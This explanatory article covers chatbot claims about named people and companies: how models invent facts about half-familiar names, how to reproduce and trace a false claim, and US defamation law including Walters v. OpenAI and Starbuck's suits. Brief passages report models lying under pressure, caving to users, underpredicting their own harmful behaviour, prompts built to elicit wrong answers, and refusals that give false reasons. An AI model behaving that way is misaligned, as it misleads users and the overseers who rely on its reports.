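# Legal and commercial pressure on what language models say about people and companies

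## How a language model comes to make claims about a named person or company

Language models generate text by repeatedly predicting the next fragment, which they learn to do from a very large body of human writing. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on them. People ask these chatbots about other people and companies, such as a surgeon or a firm that wants a deposit, and the answers contain factual claims about them. Some of the claims are false and do damage, and some are true but unwelcome to those they describe. When someone complains, the developer has to decide what its model may output about that person or company.

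In an invented example, a homeowner asks a chatbot whether to buy solar panels from a company called Tarnbeck Solar. The chatbot answers that the company's director, Orla Venn, has a conviction for fraud, that a regulator has fined the company, and that its service is poor. Tarnbeck's lawyers write to the chatbot's developer and demand that it stop all three claims. The conviction is false, the fine is real, and the claim about service is an opinion that some customers share and others would dispute. If the developer simply gives way, it will remove the true claim and the opinion along with the false claim.

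Only the fraud claim has obvious legal weight. Defamation means publishing a false statement that harms the reputation of the person or company it is about. A statement is published once it is communicated to at least one person other than its subject, so one homeowner reading one answer may be enough.

*Reputation Management in the ChatGPT Era* (Binns and Edwards, 2024) describes several real complaints of this sort, involving different kinds of error. ChatGPT named Brian Hood, an Australian mayor, as a guilty party in a real foreign bribery scandal in which he had been the whistleblower. Jeffrey Battle, a technology expert, was said to have committed the crimes of a convicted terrorist with the same name. ChatGPT apparently invented an embezzlement by a Georgia radio host named Walters and an accusation of sexual harassment against the law professor Jonathan Turley.

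### Where a claim can come from

The fraud claim about Venn could have reached the homeowner by several routes, and the developer has different tools on each.

The most obscure route runs through the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts until the model predicts text well. The weights contain no file on Orla Venn that an engineer could open and correct. According to *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?* (Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley, 2023), a model can generate accurate text about alleged crimes when a name appears often in the training data, as Richard Nixon's does. For a rarer name, it relies on statistical association. An older version of ChatGPT generated the false claim that Lemley, a law professor, had been found liable for misappropriating trade secrets. The likely cause is his academic articles about trade secrets. Such an answer can include invented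 quotations from invented newspaper articles, so it reads like a true one.

A developer can change the weights by choosing different training data or by fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) reports that fine-tuning a model on facts new to it can cause it to hallucinate, or produce fluent but false or unsupported output. Those experiments replaced whole categories of training facts, so a single correction about Venn may not have the same effect, but the results are a reason to test whether it introduces errors into the model's other answers.

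Claims that come from retrieval are easier to trace. Many chatbots fetch documents when someone asks a question and give them to the model to answer from. If one of those pages carries the fraud story, because a rival planted it or a journalist confused two people called Venn, the model may well repeat it. In *When the Text Is Silent*, Wang and Song (2026) tested three commercial models in October 2026 on short texts about 995 public figures. Some texts contradicted the real person's occupation, age or country, and the models were instructed to label only what the text supported. In the main test, no model chose the remembered fact over the contradicting text. The study tested labelling rather than web search, but it suggests that a false claim on a fetched page can override a correct fact the model has learned. The developer can respond by excluding a site, ranking sources differently, or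 requiring that a fetched page support each claim.

When the text did not give the person's occupation, two of the models correctly answered that they could not tell. GPT-5.6 Luna answered from memory, supplying an occupation 17 percentage points more often for a famous name than for a made-up name in the same text. Of the 359 labels it supplied for famous names this way, 354 were true of the real person, but the text supported none of them. Such answers look harmless for a celebrity, and a fact-checker would miss them, but they might be less accurate for the director of a solar company. Adding a one-sentence reminder that the person in the text might only share a famous name eliminated the effect, and so did masking the name.

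A model's claims also depend on the developer's instructions, text that the developer, or a business building on the model, places before the user's question. Users usually do not see it. The developer or business might instruct the model to be careful with criminal allegations, recommend a partner's products, or avoid discussing Tarnbeck. Editing this text takes minutes and no retraining, so it is the easiest place to intervene, though the effects are not always the intended ones. When Wang and Song added a warning that annotators with low accuracy would lose their place on the project, GPT-5.6 Luna's unsupported occupation labels rose by another 8.7 points. Promising a bonus for every specific answer raised them by 12.4 points.

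The last source of a claim is the user's prompt. Someone who asks why a court convicted Orla Venn has already supplied the claim that she was convicted, and a compliant model may build on it. Subtler wording can also lead to errors. *HACK* (2025) describes prompts designed to draw wrong answers from models that demonstrably hold the right one. One such prompt places the question in a story about two students, Alice and Bob, revising for a general knowledge test. The developer does not write the user's prompt, but can train the model to challenge a false premise or check the finished answer before the user sees it. The bluntest such check is a name filter, a rule outside the model that stops or replaces an answer when a listed name appears. It works whatever the source of the claim, but it blocks the true claim that Venn was fined as well as the false claim that she was convicted.

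### Why models invent facts about half-familiar names

Training on raw text rewards plausible continuations, and admitting ignorance is seldom the most plausible one. Researchers at Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, gave an example in a March 2025 study on their Transformer Circuits Thread. They had Claude 3.5 Haiku, without its chat formatting, complete a sentence about the sport that Michael Batkin plays. The model had no information about anyone of that name, but it answered "pickleball" because a sentence like that nearly always ends in a sport. When it was asked the same thing as a chatbot, after the later training that makes it an assistant, the model apologised and declined to answer.

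So something inside the chatbot separates names it can answer questions about from names it can't. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for this mechanism in *Do I Know This Entity?*, using small open models, chiefly Google's Gemma 2. They asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. A name counted as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. They then used a sparse autoencoder, a network that splits a model's internal activity into patterns called features, many of which people can interpret. They scored each feature by the share of known names on which it fired minus the share of unknown names on which it fired. Some features fired almost only on known names and others almost only on unknown ones, across all four types.

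That correlation might not be causal, so the researchers intervened on the features directly. They replaced *x*, the model's internal activity at the end of a name, with *x* + α*d*, where *d* is the feature's direction and α sets the strength. Boosting the unknown-name feature made the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 refuse almost all of 100 questions about unknown names, and it could make the model refuse a question about a well-known basketball player. Boosting the known-name feature made it invent facts about a player who does not exist. The unknown-name feature also reduced the attention that later parts of the network paid to the name, which the model normally uses to extract facts about it. These effects were weaker in the larger models.

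The Anthropic study found a similar arrangement in Claude 3.5 Haiku. It also found that refusal seems to be the default. Features for "can't answer" switch on for almost any question in the chat format. Features for a familiar name, such as Michael Jordan, switch them off, but Batkin's name does not, so the model refuses.

The weakness is that a name can be familiar to the model even when the requested fact is not. When asked to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model gave a famous one that he did not write. Known-name features were active, though more weakly than for Jordan, and were inhibiting the refusal. When the researchers suppressed those features, the model eventually declined to answer. Activating the unknown-name features was not enough to produce a refusal about Jordan, and the interventions had to be very strong to have interesting effects, so the circuit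 described on the Transformer Circuits Thread is probably only part of the mechanism.

The same mechanism could plausibly lead a model to make an unfounded claim about Venn. The name appears in a handful of trade articles, which is enough to make it somewhat familiar and weaken the default refusal. The model then answers a question about Venn's record without any information about it, so it writes a sentence that fits the general association between company directors, fines and fraud.

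Later tests mostly support the distinction between familiarity and knowledge. *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (Brzezinka, 2026) studied four Polish models with 1.5 to 11 billion parameters. The models' internal activity separated famous names from fabricated ones almost perfectly, scoring 0.95 to 1.00 on a scale where 0.5 is chance. Yet under strict grading, which also penalised some answers for being cut short, the smallest model was fully correct about none of 42 famous athletes, and the largest was fully correct about 19. The models usually failed by identifying the person correctly and then adding false achievements, such as a world championship that the footballer Robert Lewandowski never won. Their 2,520 answers, many of them about obscure or nonexistent athletes, included only two refusals and one hedge.

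The familiarity signal was present, but the model did not use it. In a follow-up, *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models*, Brzezinka (2026) strengthened or weakened a familiarity direction in Gemma-4-12B, a model that does refuse unprompted. Weakening it raised refusals on well-known names from 24% to 100%, and strengthening it cut refusals on unknown names from 73% to zero. Recognising whether a name is familiar and declining to answer about it are separate steps that training has to connect, so developers can influence whether a model declines.

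All of these are small or older models, but newer commercial ones still have the fault. When told not to guess, the three that Wang and Song tested claimed to recognise between 5% and 20% of made-up names.

Most people with a public role but no fame are probably half-familiar to a model. Li and Shi (2026), in *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You*, asked 36 models about 4,685 people and things, and counted a model as recognising a name only if it supplied a specific true fact that was not in the question. On average, 40% of the models recognised a working researcher and 12% recognised a gold medallist from the International Mathematical Olympiad. The rest declined, stayed vague or invented something. The models generally recognised software tools more often than the people who made them. By analogy, a model may know a fair amount about Tarnbeck and almost nothing about its director, Venn.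 That is a problem if recognising the company is enough to make the model less likely to refuse questions about Venn.

How often a model invents an answer also depends on the kind of fact requested. *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested four models with questions about made-up people, covering 15 kinds of fact, such as which instrument someone plays. Some kinds are "linear", meaning that roughly one fixed calculation leads from the model's representation of any person to an answer. That calculation gives a result even for a person who does not exist. The more linear the kind of fact, the more often the models invented an answer instead of refusing (correlations of 0.58 to 0.84).

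Asking the chatbot whether it is sure does not help much. When Ferrando and colleagues asked Gemma 2 whether it knew a given name, it leaned towards yes even for unknown names.

### Honesty, accuracy and silence

A model is honest if it asserts only what it believes, and accurate if what it asserts is true. Belief here is shorthand for whatever the model's internal signals, or its answers across many wordings of a question, indicate that it holds. If the model believes and repeats a false news report of Venn's conviction from its training data, its answer is honest but inaccurate. If it knows about the fine but says that Tarnbeck has a clean record, its answer is dishonest.

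Invented claims fall between these. In a small Gemma chat model, Ferrando and colleagues found a feature, active before the answer began, that distinguished upcoming errors from correct answers with a score of 0.73 on the same scale as above. That is too low for a lie detector, but it does mean that the model states some falsehoods confidently despite an internal sign of uncertainty. How well a model's confidence matches how often its claims are true is called calibration, and researchers can measure it. About nine in ten of the claims a calibrated model makes with 90% confidence are true.

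Silence can be the right response, but it is neither honest nor accurate, because it asserts nothing. A good model with no reliable source on Venn's supposed conviction would abstain, which means declining to make a claim because the evidence for it is too weak. Leaving out the fine is different, because the evidence for it is strong. A refusal can also be dishonest if the model gives a false reason for it, such as saying that no information exists when the subject is actually off limits because of a lawyer's letter.

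Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026), in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, use the word abstention more broadly, for any withheld answer, and distinguish three reasons for it: an unclear question, missing knowledge, and a conflict with human values such as safety. In the 4-billion-parameter model they studied, these kinds of abstention shared part of their internal mechanism, and pushing the model towards one also changed the others. If that holds for training in large models, which they did not test, a developer that trains its model to avoid legally risky names could end up with a model that also avoids questions it could answer well.

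### Who applies pressure, and how

People who sue tend to sue the developer. Binns's own experience shows why. A clickbait website published a quotation from him that he never gave. The site's owners were hard to identify and may have had no assets, and an injunction against them would not stop a chatbot from producing the same words for someone else. OpenAI is easier to find and can pay. But Binns and Edwards point out that libel law focuses on damages and does less to prevent further false statements.

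Data protection laws in Europe and more than 120 other jurisdictions give living people rights over data about them, including the right to have errors corrected, and the regulators that enforce these laws can order a developer to act. Binns and Edwards raise the possibility that a demand could extend to deleting a whole model. Only Venn has these rights, because Tarnbeck is a company, so they may help with the conviction but will not help with the fine.

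A demand letter costs far less than either, and no judge reviews it. The developer's staff have to work out which of Tarnbeck's complaints are sound, though few of them have heard of the company, and blocking its name is quicker. So a weak complaint from someone with lawyers is more likely to succeed than it should be.

Money can also be used to add claims rather than remove them. Tarnbeck could pay for advertising beside the answers, or for flattering articles that retrieval will pick up the next time someone asks about solar panels. If Tarnbeck were a large customer of the developer, or the homeowner had asked about the developer's own record, the developer would have its own reason to soften the answer, even if nobody sent a letter.

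## Reproducing a disputed statement and finding its cause

Tarnbeck's letter quotes one sentence from one answer. Before choosing a remedy, the developer needs to know whether the chatbot still makes the claim, how often, and why. The cause matters most, because excluding a bad web page won't help if the model invented the conviction.

### Recording the answer and running it again

The record should contain the full answer, the date and time, the exact model version and everything the model received, including the homeowner's question, any earlier turns in the conversation and the developer's instructions. It should also contain the settings, such as whether web search was on and the temperature, which controls how random the choice of each word is.

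Staff should save copies of any pages the model fetched, because pages change. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) ran into this problem in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, a study of the summaries that a language model writes above Google's search results. Their crawler sometimes reached a weather page hours or days after Google had summarised it, so figures that were probably right at the time counted as unsupported. Answers change too. When LG München I (2026), a regional court in Munich, ruled on an overview that had merged two publishers with unrelated firms, Google was already showing different text, but the publishers had kept dated copies of the original.

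Staff then ask the same question many times. The Miami Herald reports that Google may produce an accurate overview and an inaccurate one for the same query seconds apart. If a chatbot makes a false claim in 4% of its answers, someone who asks three times has an 88% chance of missing it. So "we could not reproduce this" is a weak reply to Tarnbeck unless staff also say how many times they tried.

Every run needs a new conversation with the account's memory switched off. Within a conversation, the model's earlier answers are part of the input for the next one, so ten answers from one chat are not independent evidence.

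Before they start counting, staff also need a written rule for what qualifies as the false claim. "Venn was convicted of fraud" counts. "Some websites accuse Venn of fraud" is a different claim and probably needs its own column. An answer that makes clear it is describing a different Orla Venn doesn't count.

### What 300 runs can establish

Suppose that 12 of 300 runs contain the false conviction. The observed rate is 4%, but another 300 runs would give a slightly different count. A Wilson interval is a standard way to calculate the range of true rates that fit such a result reasonably well. If *p* is the observed share, *n* the number of runs and *z* = 1.96 for 95% confidence, the two ends of the range are

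(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

For 12 in 300 this gives about 2.3% to 6.9%, or 230 to 690 false answers for every 10,000 times people ask the question. The simpler textbook formula, *p* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), does almost as well here. But it fails when the count is zero, because it gives a range from 0% to 0%, and 300 runs without the false claim don't prove that it can never come back.

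Suppose the developer applies a fix, and none of the next 300 runs contains the conviction. If the true rate were still 1%, the chance of 300 clean runs would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. Staff therefore can't confidently exclude a rate of about 1%, or 100 false answers in 10,000 queries. This upper limit is roughly three divided by the number of clean runs, so lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000 clean runs. For 300 clean runs, the Wilson formula, which allows for error in both directions, gives a slightly higher limit of 1.3%.

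A test that is too small can make an ineffective fix look successful. If a model makes a claim in 4% of its answers and the developer changes nothing, 50 reruns of the question will still fail to produce the claim 13% of the time. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) examines the same mistake in published claims that a model shrunk to run more cheaply performs as well as the original. The audit checked whether each evaluation was large enough to have detected the difference that its publisher called negligible, which is a separate question from whether the claim was correct.

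Partial improvements are also easy to misread, because even a drop of more than half can be due to chance. Suppose a model gives 12 false answers in 300 before a fix and 5 in 300 after it. If the fix did nothing, a gap at least that large would still arise about one time in seven.

All these figures describe one prompt. The next homeowner will word the question differently, and small changes in wording can affect the answer. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (Lee, 2026) tested six models on matching three handwritten exam answers to the ages of their writers. Telling the best-performing model that the answers came from a community-college biology final made it significantly less accurate, while a neutral label did not. Adding one sentence about how writers adapt to their audience raised one model's accuracy by 21 points and had no detectable effect on three others. The form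 of the question mattered even more. Claude Fable 5 placed the 17-year-old's answer correctly in 33 of 36 trials when it could choose among three ages, but only 26% of its estimates were acceptable when it had to name an age unaided. The study was small, used only three texts and did not concern reputations, but it suggests that a clean result on "Does Orla Venn have a criminal record?" may not carry over to "Tell me about Orla Venn".

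It is better to spread the 300 runs over, say, 30 wordings with ten runs each. Suppose that eight of the 12 false answers then come from one wording and four from another. The average is still 4%, but people who use the worst wording get the false conviction 80% of the time, and people who use any of the 28 others may never see it. The interval of 2.3% to 6.9% is also too narrow, because it is calculated as if the runs were 300 independent draws from everything people might ask. Two of the 30 wordings produced the claim, which gives a Wilson interval of about 2% to 21% for the share of wordings that do so. Even this assumes that the 30 wordings resemble what real users type, so staff should take them from logs where privacy rules allow.

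### Checking the cited pages

If the answer includes links, someone has to open them and compare each claim with the linked pages. Xu and colleagues used five labels that would work in a complaint file. A claim is clear if a cited page directly supports it, vague if a page supports it only in broader terms, ambiguous if the cited pages conflict, incorrect if a page contradicts it, and omitted if no page addresses it.

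Researchers ran 55,393 trending searches in March and April 2026, collected 7,583 overviews and used a language model to check 98,020 separate claims against the full text of the cited pages. The model judged 11.0% of the claims unsupported, classing 7.0% as omitted, 2.7% as incorrect and 1.4% as ambiguous. Human reviewers agreed with 98 of 100 sampled verdicts. But the researchers didn't read cited posts on social media and video sites. If those posts supported every doubtful claim in the overviews that cited them, the unsupported share would fall to about 5.3%.

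Other researchers have found far worse results. For *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) put 3,611 health questions to Google in September 2026. Their automated checker rated only 47.1% of the 12,175 statements it could check as supported by the cited pages. The checker was stricter than human readers, and correcting for that raised the estimate to 56.7% (95% interval: 45% to 69%). Separately, 20.8% of all statements were factual claims with no citation. When one parent asked whether to call a doctor after a child bumped their head, the overview advised keeping the child awake, but none of the cited pages gave that advice.

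The subject matter can't explain the gap, because health was the best-supported category in Xu and colleagues' study, at 94.8%. Their health sample had only 74 overviews, though, and came from trending searches, most of which are a few words long. The questions Agnoli and colleagues used averaged 44 words and often needed several pieces of medical advice in reply. The two teams also used different checkers.

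The AI company Oumi used a third design at the request of the New York Times. Webb (2026), in *Oumi's Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy*, reports that 91% of 1,609 overviews answered a factual question correctly, but that the cited sources supported only 67% of the overviews' claims. 39% of the overviews were both correct and fully supported. Oumi checked claims against only the passages Google linked to, not the whole pages, which would tend to lower the score. Oumi also sells the technology behind its checker. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* quotes Google as saying the study has "serious holes", and reports that the share of correct answers that readers could not verify from the links rose from 37% to 56% with a newer model. The same two percentages appear in Webb's comparison of the models, which covers only 158 queries.

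The error rate depends heavily on the questions and on how strictly someone checks, so no single figure will apply to answers about Tarnbeck. Whether the rate is 11% or 50%, a link beside the fraud claim doesn't prove that the linked page contains it.

Checking whether a cited page supports a claim also does not establish whether the claim is true. Agnoli and colleagues found no relation between how well the cited pages supported an overview and how accurate it was by physicians' standards. One explanation they offer is that the model may write its answer first and find matching links afterwards. If so, the links are little help in finding what caused a statement. Testing this explanation against the alternatives would require asking the same questions with and without retrieval.

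The developer can run that comparison on its own chatbot. If the false conviction appears in 12 of 300 runs with retrieval and none of 300 without it, the fetched pages are probably the cause. If it appears about equally often in both, staff should look at the weights or the prompt. If it appears only without retrieval, the pages are correcting the model's error, and the chatbot may still repeat it when it answers without searching.

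### Testing for each cause

A model's false claim that someone was convicted of a crime can have at least six causes, and more than one may apply. Staff should change one thing at a time and count again how often the claim appears.

The simplest possible cause is that two people share a name, as in the Battle case. Staff search court records and old news for another Orla Venn. They also add identifying details to the prompt, such as Venn's employer and town. If the claim appears only when these details are left out, and the court and year in the false answers match someone else's case, the model has almost certainly mixed up two people.

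Models can merge companies in much the same way, but the evidence is usually in small details. An answer about Tarnbeck may give another firm's address, an old trading name or a product that Tarnbeck never sold. Staff can ask the model about the other firm separately and see whether the same accusations come up. If retrieval is on, they can remove the other firm's pages from the retrieved pages and rerun the question.

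Sometimes the source itself is wrong. If the cited page falsely says that a court convicted Venn and the model repeats it, checking the citation won't reveal the error. Staff can find it only by checking the court record. To confirm that the page is the cause, they exclude it and see whether the model makes the statement less often. They shouldn't treat a second page with the same story as corroboration until they know where it came from. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), an audit of AI search engines, classed about 16% of the readable cited sources as AI-generated, so the second page may be another model's version of the first.

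A model can also misread a true source. Xu and colleagues give the example of an overview that described Artemis II as orbiting the Moon, when the cited text had the spacecraft looping around it without entering orbit. In Venn's case, the page might report that the director gave evidence at somebody else's fraud trial. Staff give the model only that page and ask several times what it contains about Venn. Then they rewrite the awkward sentence to make clear that the director was a witness, not a defendant, and ask again. If the false claim disappears, they have found the cause and can leave the page in the search results.

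If no page or namesake can account for the claim, the remaining explanation is that the model invented it. Invented details often vary between runs, so one run may put the conviction in 2016 and another in 2021, each in a different court. But stable details don't rule out invention, since a model can make the same plausible guess every time. A better test is to replace Venn's name with a made-up one and keep everything else the same. If the fictitious director also acquires a fraud conviction in about 4% of runs, the claim comes from what the model associates with directors of solar companies. Someone outside the developer can't fully rule out a page that was in the training data and has since gone offline, but the developer can search the data for one.

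Finally, the wording of the prompt may have led the model to produce the falsehood. Staff run a neutral question about Venn's background and a leading question about why a court convicted Venn the same number of times. Lee compared conditions with Fisher's exact test, which calculates how likely chance alone is to produce a difference between two counts and works even when one count is zero. If the model claims Venn was convicted only in response to the leading question, the homeowner's wording was a necessary part of the cause.

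### Why the model's own account is weak evidence

Asking the chatbot why it made the claim and how many people have seen it is no substitute for reproducing the statement and tracing its cause. Litigants also rely on such answers. In *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC*, Adams (2026) let a Delaware defamation case proceed partly on a chatbot's "admission" that it had given falsehoods about the plaintiff to 2,843,917 users, and left the admission's reliability to be tested by later evidence.

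A model doesn't normally have access to other people's conversations, so a figure like that has no visible basis unless the developer has connected the model to usage logs. Its account of causes may also be unfounded, though less obviously. As *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) explains, the model produces an explanation in a separate computation, after the answer and with the answer as input. This computation may not involve whatever caused the original claim. The model may just construct a plausible story from the text of its answer, as an outsider could.

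Experiments suggest that models are poor at predicting their own behaviour. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) measured how 12 models behaved in nine evaluations, including tests of lying under pressure and giving in to a user who disputes a correct answer. They also asked each model to predict its own rates. The predictions had an average correlation of 0.04 with actual behaviour, where 1 is perfect and 0 is useless. Showing a model the exact test questions raised this to 0.24, but asking about "capable AI agents in general" did just as well, at 0.28, and the other models' predictions about themselves did better still, at 0.35. Asking a model about itself mostly added a bias, as models predicted rates of harmful behaviour 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for a generic AI agent. The 300 runs are therefore much better evidence of whether Tarnbeck's chatbot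 invents convictions than any assurance from the chatbot that it never would.

A model's fluent criticism of itself is no more reliable. After each round of guesses, Lee revealed the right answers and asked the models to explain their reasoning. DeepSeek V4's explanations mentioned its own stereotyping in 68 of 114 cases, but it had the lowest accuracy and the highest confidence of the six models in the basic version of the task.

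Models have some access to their internal states. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, inserted the activity pattern for a concept directly into a model and asked whether it noticed anything unusual. The best performers, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, detected and named the concept about 20% of the time. They also added details they may have made up. In a similar experiment on a smaller model, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, raised detection from 0.3% to 39.9% by adding a document to the prompt arguing that AI introspection is possible. False alarms hardly increased, so the model had the information all along, but its report depended on how the researchers asked. This makes a chatbot's confession harder to use as evidence.

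Training may help models describe their own behaviour more accurately. *Introspective Coupling* (2026) reports that models trained to predict their own behaviour can come to describe it better than their training examples do, even after that behaviour has drifted. Blandfort and Pawar found their own attempt less encouraging, because training improved narrow predictions but also changed the behaviour the model was supposed to predict.

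An explanation from the chatbot can still be a useful lead. If the explanation is that it confused Venn with a namesake, staff can look for the namesake in the court records and then run the test with identifying details. They should search the logs to find out how many people saw the claim.

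## Whether a model's statement is defamatory in the United States

Defamation in the United States is mostly a matter of state law, and judges have so far applied the ordinary rules to chatbots. The details vary by state, but the plaintiff (the person or company suing) generally has to prove that the defendant made a false statement of fact about the plaintiff, that the statement reached somebody else, that the defendant was at fault, and that the statement caused harm.

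### A false statement about the plaintiff that reaches someone else

The claim that Orla Venn has a fraud conviction is a statement of fact, because court records can disprove it. The regulator's fine is real, and truth is a complete defence however many customers Tarnbeck loses. "Poor service" is closer to opinion, because no record could prove or disprove it. But an opinion can imply a false fact. For that reason, the Supreme Court refused to give opinions a blanket exemption from defamation law in *Milkovich v. Lorain Journal* (1990). If the chatbot answered that Tarnbeck's service is poor "even by the standards of firms that forge signatures", Tarnbeck could sue over the implied claim that it forges signatures.

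A false statement can also consist entirely of true parts. In *Libel by Chatbot?* (2026), Browning, a retired Texas appeals judge, calls this "libel by juxtaposition". In the Battle case, for example, a summary on Microsoft's Bing search engine listed Jeffery Battle's real degrees and teaching post, then continued, "However, Battle was sentenced to eighteen years in prison". The man sentenced was Jeffrey Leon Battle, who had tried to join the Taliban. Each fact was true of one of the two men, but joining the facts with "however" implied that they were about the same person.

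Browning also describes libel by omission, in which a true answer leaves out a fact that changes its meaning. An account of the manslaughter case against the actor Alec Baldwin would do this if it didn't mention that the case was thrown out. Similarly, if an appeal tribunal had cancelled Tarnbeck's fine, an answer that mentioned only the fine could mislead even though a regulator did impose it.

The statement must be about the plaintiff, but the defendant need not have intended that. Browning cites a 1997 case in which the Arkansas Supreme Court upheld a verdict against a newspaper. Its story about the indictment of a lawyer called Eugene Fitzhugh included a photograph of a different lawyer, J. Michael Fitzhugh. A model makes much the same error when it attributes facts about one person to another.

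Companies and their directors have separate reputations. Under the general American rule, a false accusation against a director defames the company only if it also discredits how the company does business. Venn can sue over the invented conviction. Tarnbeck probably can too if the supposed fraud involved selling solar panels, but its case would be much weaker if the fraud involved a personal mortgage application.

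Publication requires only one reader other than the person the statement is about, such as the homeowner. A plaintiff who types in their own name and reads the answer alone has not shown publication, and 300 test runs that nobody else saw don't prove it either. The developer's logs may be the only good evidence of who received a claim, and a plaintiff usually can't get them until discovery, when each side must hand over relevant documents.

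### Fault and harm

How much fault a plaintiff must prove depends on who the plaintiff is. In *Gertz v. Robert Welch* (1974), the Supreme Court let states set their own standard for private people, as long as it required some fault. Most chose negligence, which here means taking less care than a reasonable publisher would.

A public figure has to prove actual malice, a standard that the Supreme Court set for public officials in *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964) and later extended to public figures. Actual malice means knowing that a statement is false or recklessly disregarding whether it is, and it doesn't require spite. To prove recklessness, the plaintiff has to show that the defendant had serious doubts about the statement and published it anyway, so carelessness isn't enough. The evidence must also be "clear and convincing", a higher bar than "more likely than not".

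Film stars and senior politicians are public figures for nearly every purpose. Other people become public figures only for a controversy they have joined. Venn is probably a private person, but might count as a limited-purpose public figure in a dispute over solar subsidies after campaigning about them on television. Companies aren't automatically in either group, so judges consider factors such as the company's prominence and whether it entered a public controversy.

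The fault has to belong to people at the developer, because the law does not attribute a state of mind to the model. Browning argues that there is plenty of human conduct to examine, because people select the training data, set the parameters and build the safeguards. This argument is strong for negligence, since Venn's lawyers could ask whether the developer had tested for mix-ups between namesakes or whether anybody read complaints. It is weaker for actual malice, because nobody at the company had seen the sentence about Venn before the model generated it.

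States differ in what proof of harm they require. Many presume that a false accusation of crime or professional misconduct did damage, a doctrine called defamation per se. Under *Gertz*, however, when the subject is of public concern, a private plaintiff who proves only negligence can recover compensation for actual injury, but not presumed or punitive damages. Actual injury includes humiliation and distress as well as lost income. A company can't feel distress, so it will usually need to show lost business.

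Companies can also sue for trade libel, which covers false statements about the quality of goods or services rather than the honesty of the business. If the chatbot falsely said that a fault makes Tarnbeck's panels catch fire, trade libel would be the natural claim. It is generally harder to win than defamation because the company must usually prove that the statement was false, that the defendant knew this or was reckless about it, and that the statement caused a specific financial loss. Some statements fit both claims. For example, a false report that Tarnbeck knowingly sells dangerous panels attacks both the product and the firm's honesty.

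In *Bose v. Consumers Union* (1984), a product review had described the sound of instruments through Bose loudspeakers as wandering "about the room". The trial judge found the description false and treated Bose as a public figure, but the Supreme Court ruled against the company because an inaccurate choice of words did not prove actual malice. A developer whose model misdescribes a product therefore faces less legal risk than one whose model invents a crime, even if the product claim does more financial harm to the company it describes.

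### Walters v. OpenAI

In May 2025 a Georgia trial court applied these rules to ChatGPT and ruled for OpenAI without a trial. According to the law firm Loeb & Loeb's summary, *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C*, a journalist named Frederick Riehl was researching a lawsuit by the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun rights group, against the attorney general of Washington state. He pasted parts of the complaint into ChatGPT and received an accurate summary. He then gave it a link to the complaint, and ChatGPT responded that it could not open links. After Riehl tried several more times, it produced a summary anyway, in which the foundation's treasurer was named as Mark Walters, a radio host, and was accused of embezzlement.

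OpenAI won on three independent grounds. One was that the output had no defamatory meaning, because Georgia law requires a statement that readers could reasonably take as stating actual facts. The judge considered "a reasonable reader in Riehl's position", as quoted in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* on Eric Goldman's blog. ChatGPT had warned Riehl that it could not read the link and that its knowledge stopped at a certain date, and OpenAI's terms warned of errors. Riehl also had a press release and a copy of the real complaint, and knew within 90 minutes that the accusation was false.

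On fault, Walters offered no evidence of what a reasonable company would have done differently. OpenAI's expert testified that the company led the industry in reducing such errors, and nobody rebutted this. Walters argued that releasing a product known to invent things was itself negligent, but the judge said this would amount to strict liability, meaning liability without fault. Because Walters was at least a limited-purpose public figure on gun rights, he had to prove actual malice, a stricter standard than negligence. He could not meet it without evidence of even negligence.

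The judge's remaining ground was that Walters had admitted under oath that the output caused him no harm, which defeated any presumption of damage. Walters also could not recover punitive damages because he had never asked OpenAI for a correction, which Georgia requires for such damages.

The plaintiff's facts were very weak. The only known reader, Riehl, was an expert on the lawsuit and had the original document, and the plaintiff disclaimed any injury. A homeowner asking about Tarnbeck would have no such document and no reason to doubt the answer. The court's rejection of the argument about negligent release is the part of the ruling most likely to help developers elsewhere, because it does not depend on what Riehl knew. However, judges in other states don't have to follow a Georgia trial court.

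### Starbuck's cases against Meta and Google

Robby Starbuck is a conservative activist who campaigns against corporate diversity programmes. In April 2025 he sued Meta in Delaware because its chatbot had falsely placed him at the riot at the US Capitol on January 6, 2021. Meta settled in August 2025 and hired him as an adviser, according to Feiner's *Google is fighting the defamation battle Meta caved on*. Claims Journal reports that Starbuck dropped the case, so no court ruled on whether Meta was liable. His advisory role concerned political bias in Meta's AI, so a complaint about one false statement gave him some influence over how the model handles politics in general.

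Starbuck sued Google in the same state in October 2025 over 22 statements that its AI tools allegedly made between August 14 and October 17. Four repeated the claim about the Capitol riot. Others involved a conviction for violating a restraining order, accusations of raping a minor, and a guilty plea after shooting a man in the leg. Some mentioned an ex-wife who does not exist. Starbuck also alleges that the tools invented their sources. Google does not argue that any of the statements is true.

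This case differs most from Walters's in the history of warnings to Google. In December 2023 Starbuck posted on X about false statements from Bard, Google's chatbot at the time, and tagged the company's chief executive. A Google employee emailed him. Starbuck posted again in February 2024, and two days later the employee wrote that attempts to help had failed and that she had resigned. Starbuck sent notices that reached Google's legal department on July 31 and August 12, 2025. The first of the 22 statements appeared two days after the second notice.

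On July 24, 2026, Judge Adams denied Google's motion to dismiss the case before discovery. At this stage a judge assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true. Delaware also sets a lower bar than the federal courts, requiring only that success be possible, while federal courts require it to be plausible. Google accepted, for this motion only, that AI output can be defamatory, and Adams expressly took no position on that question.

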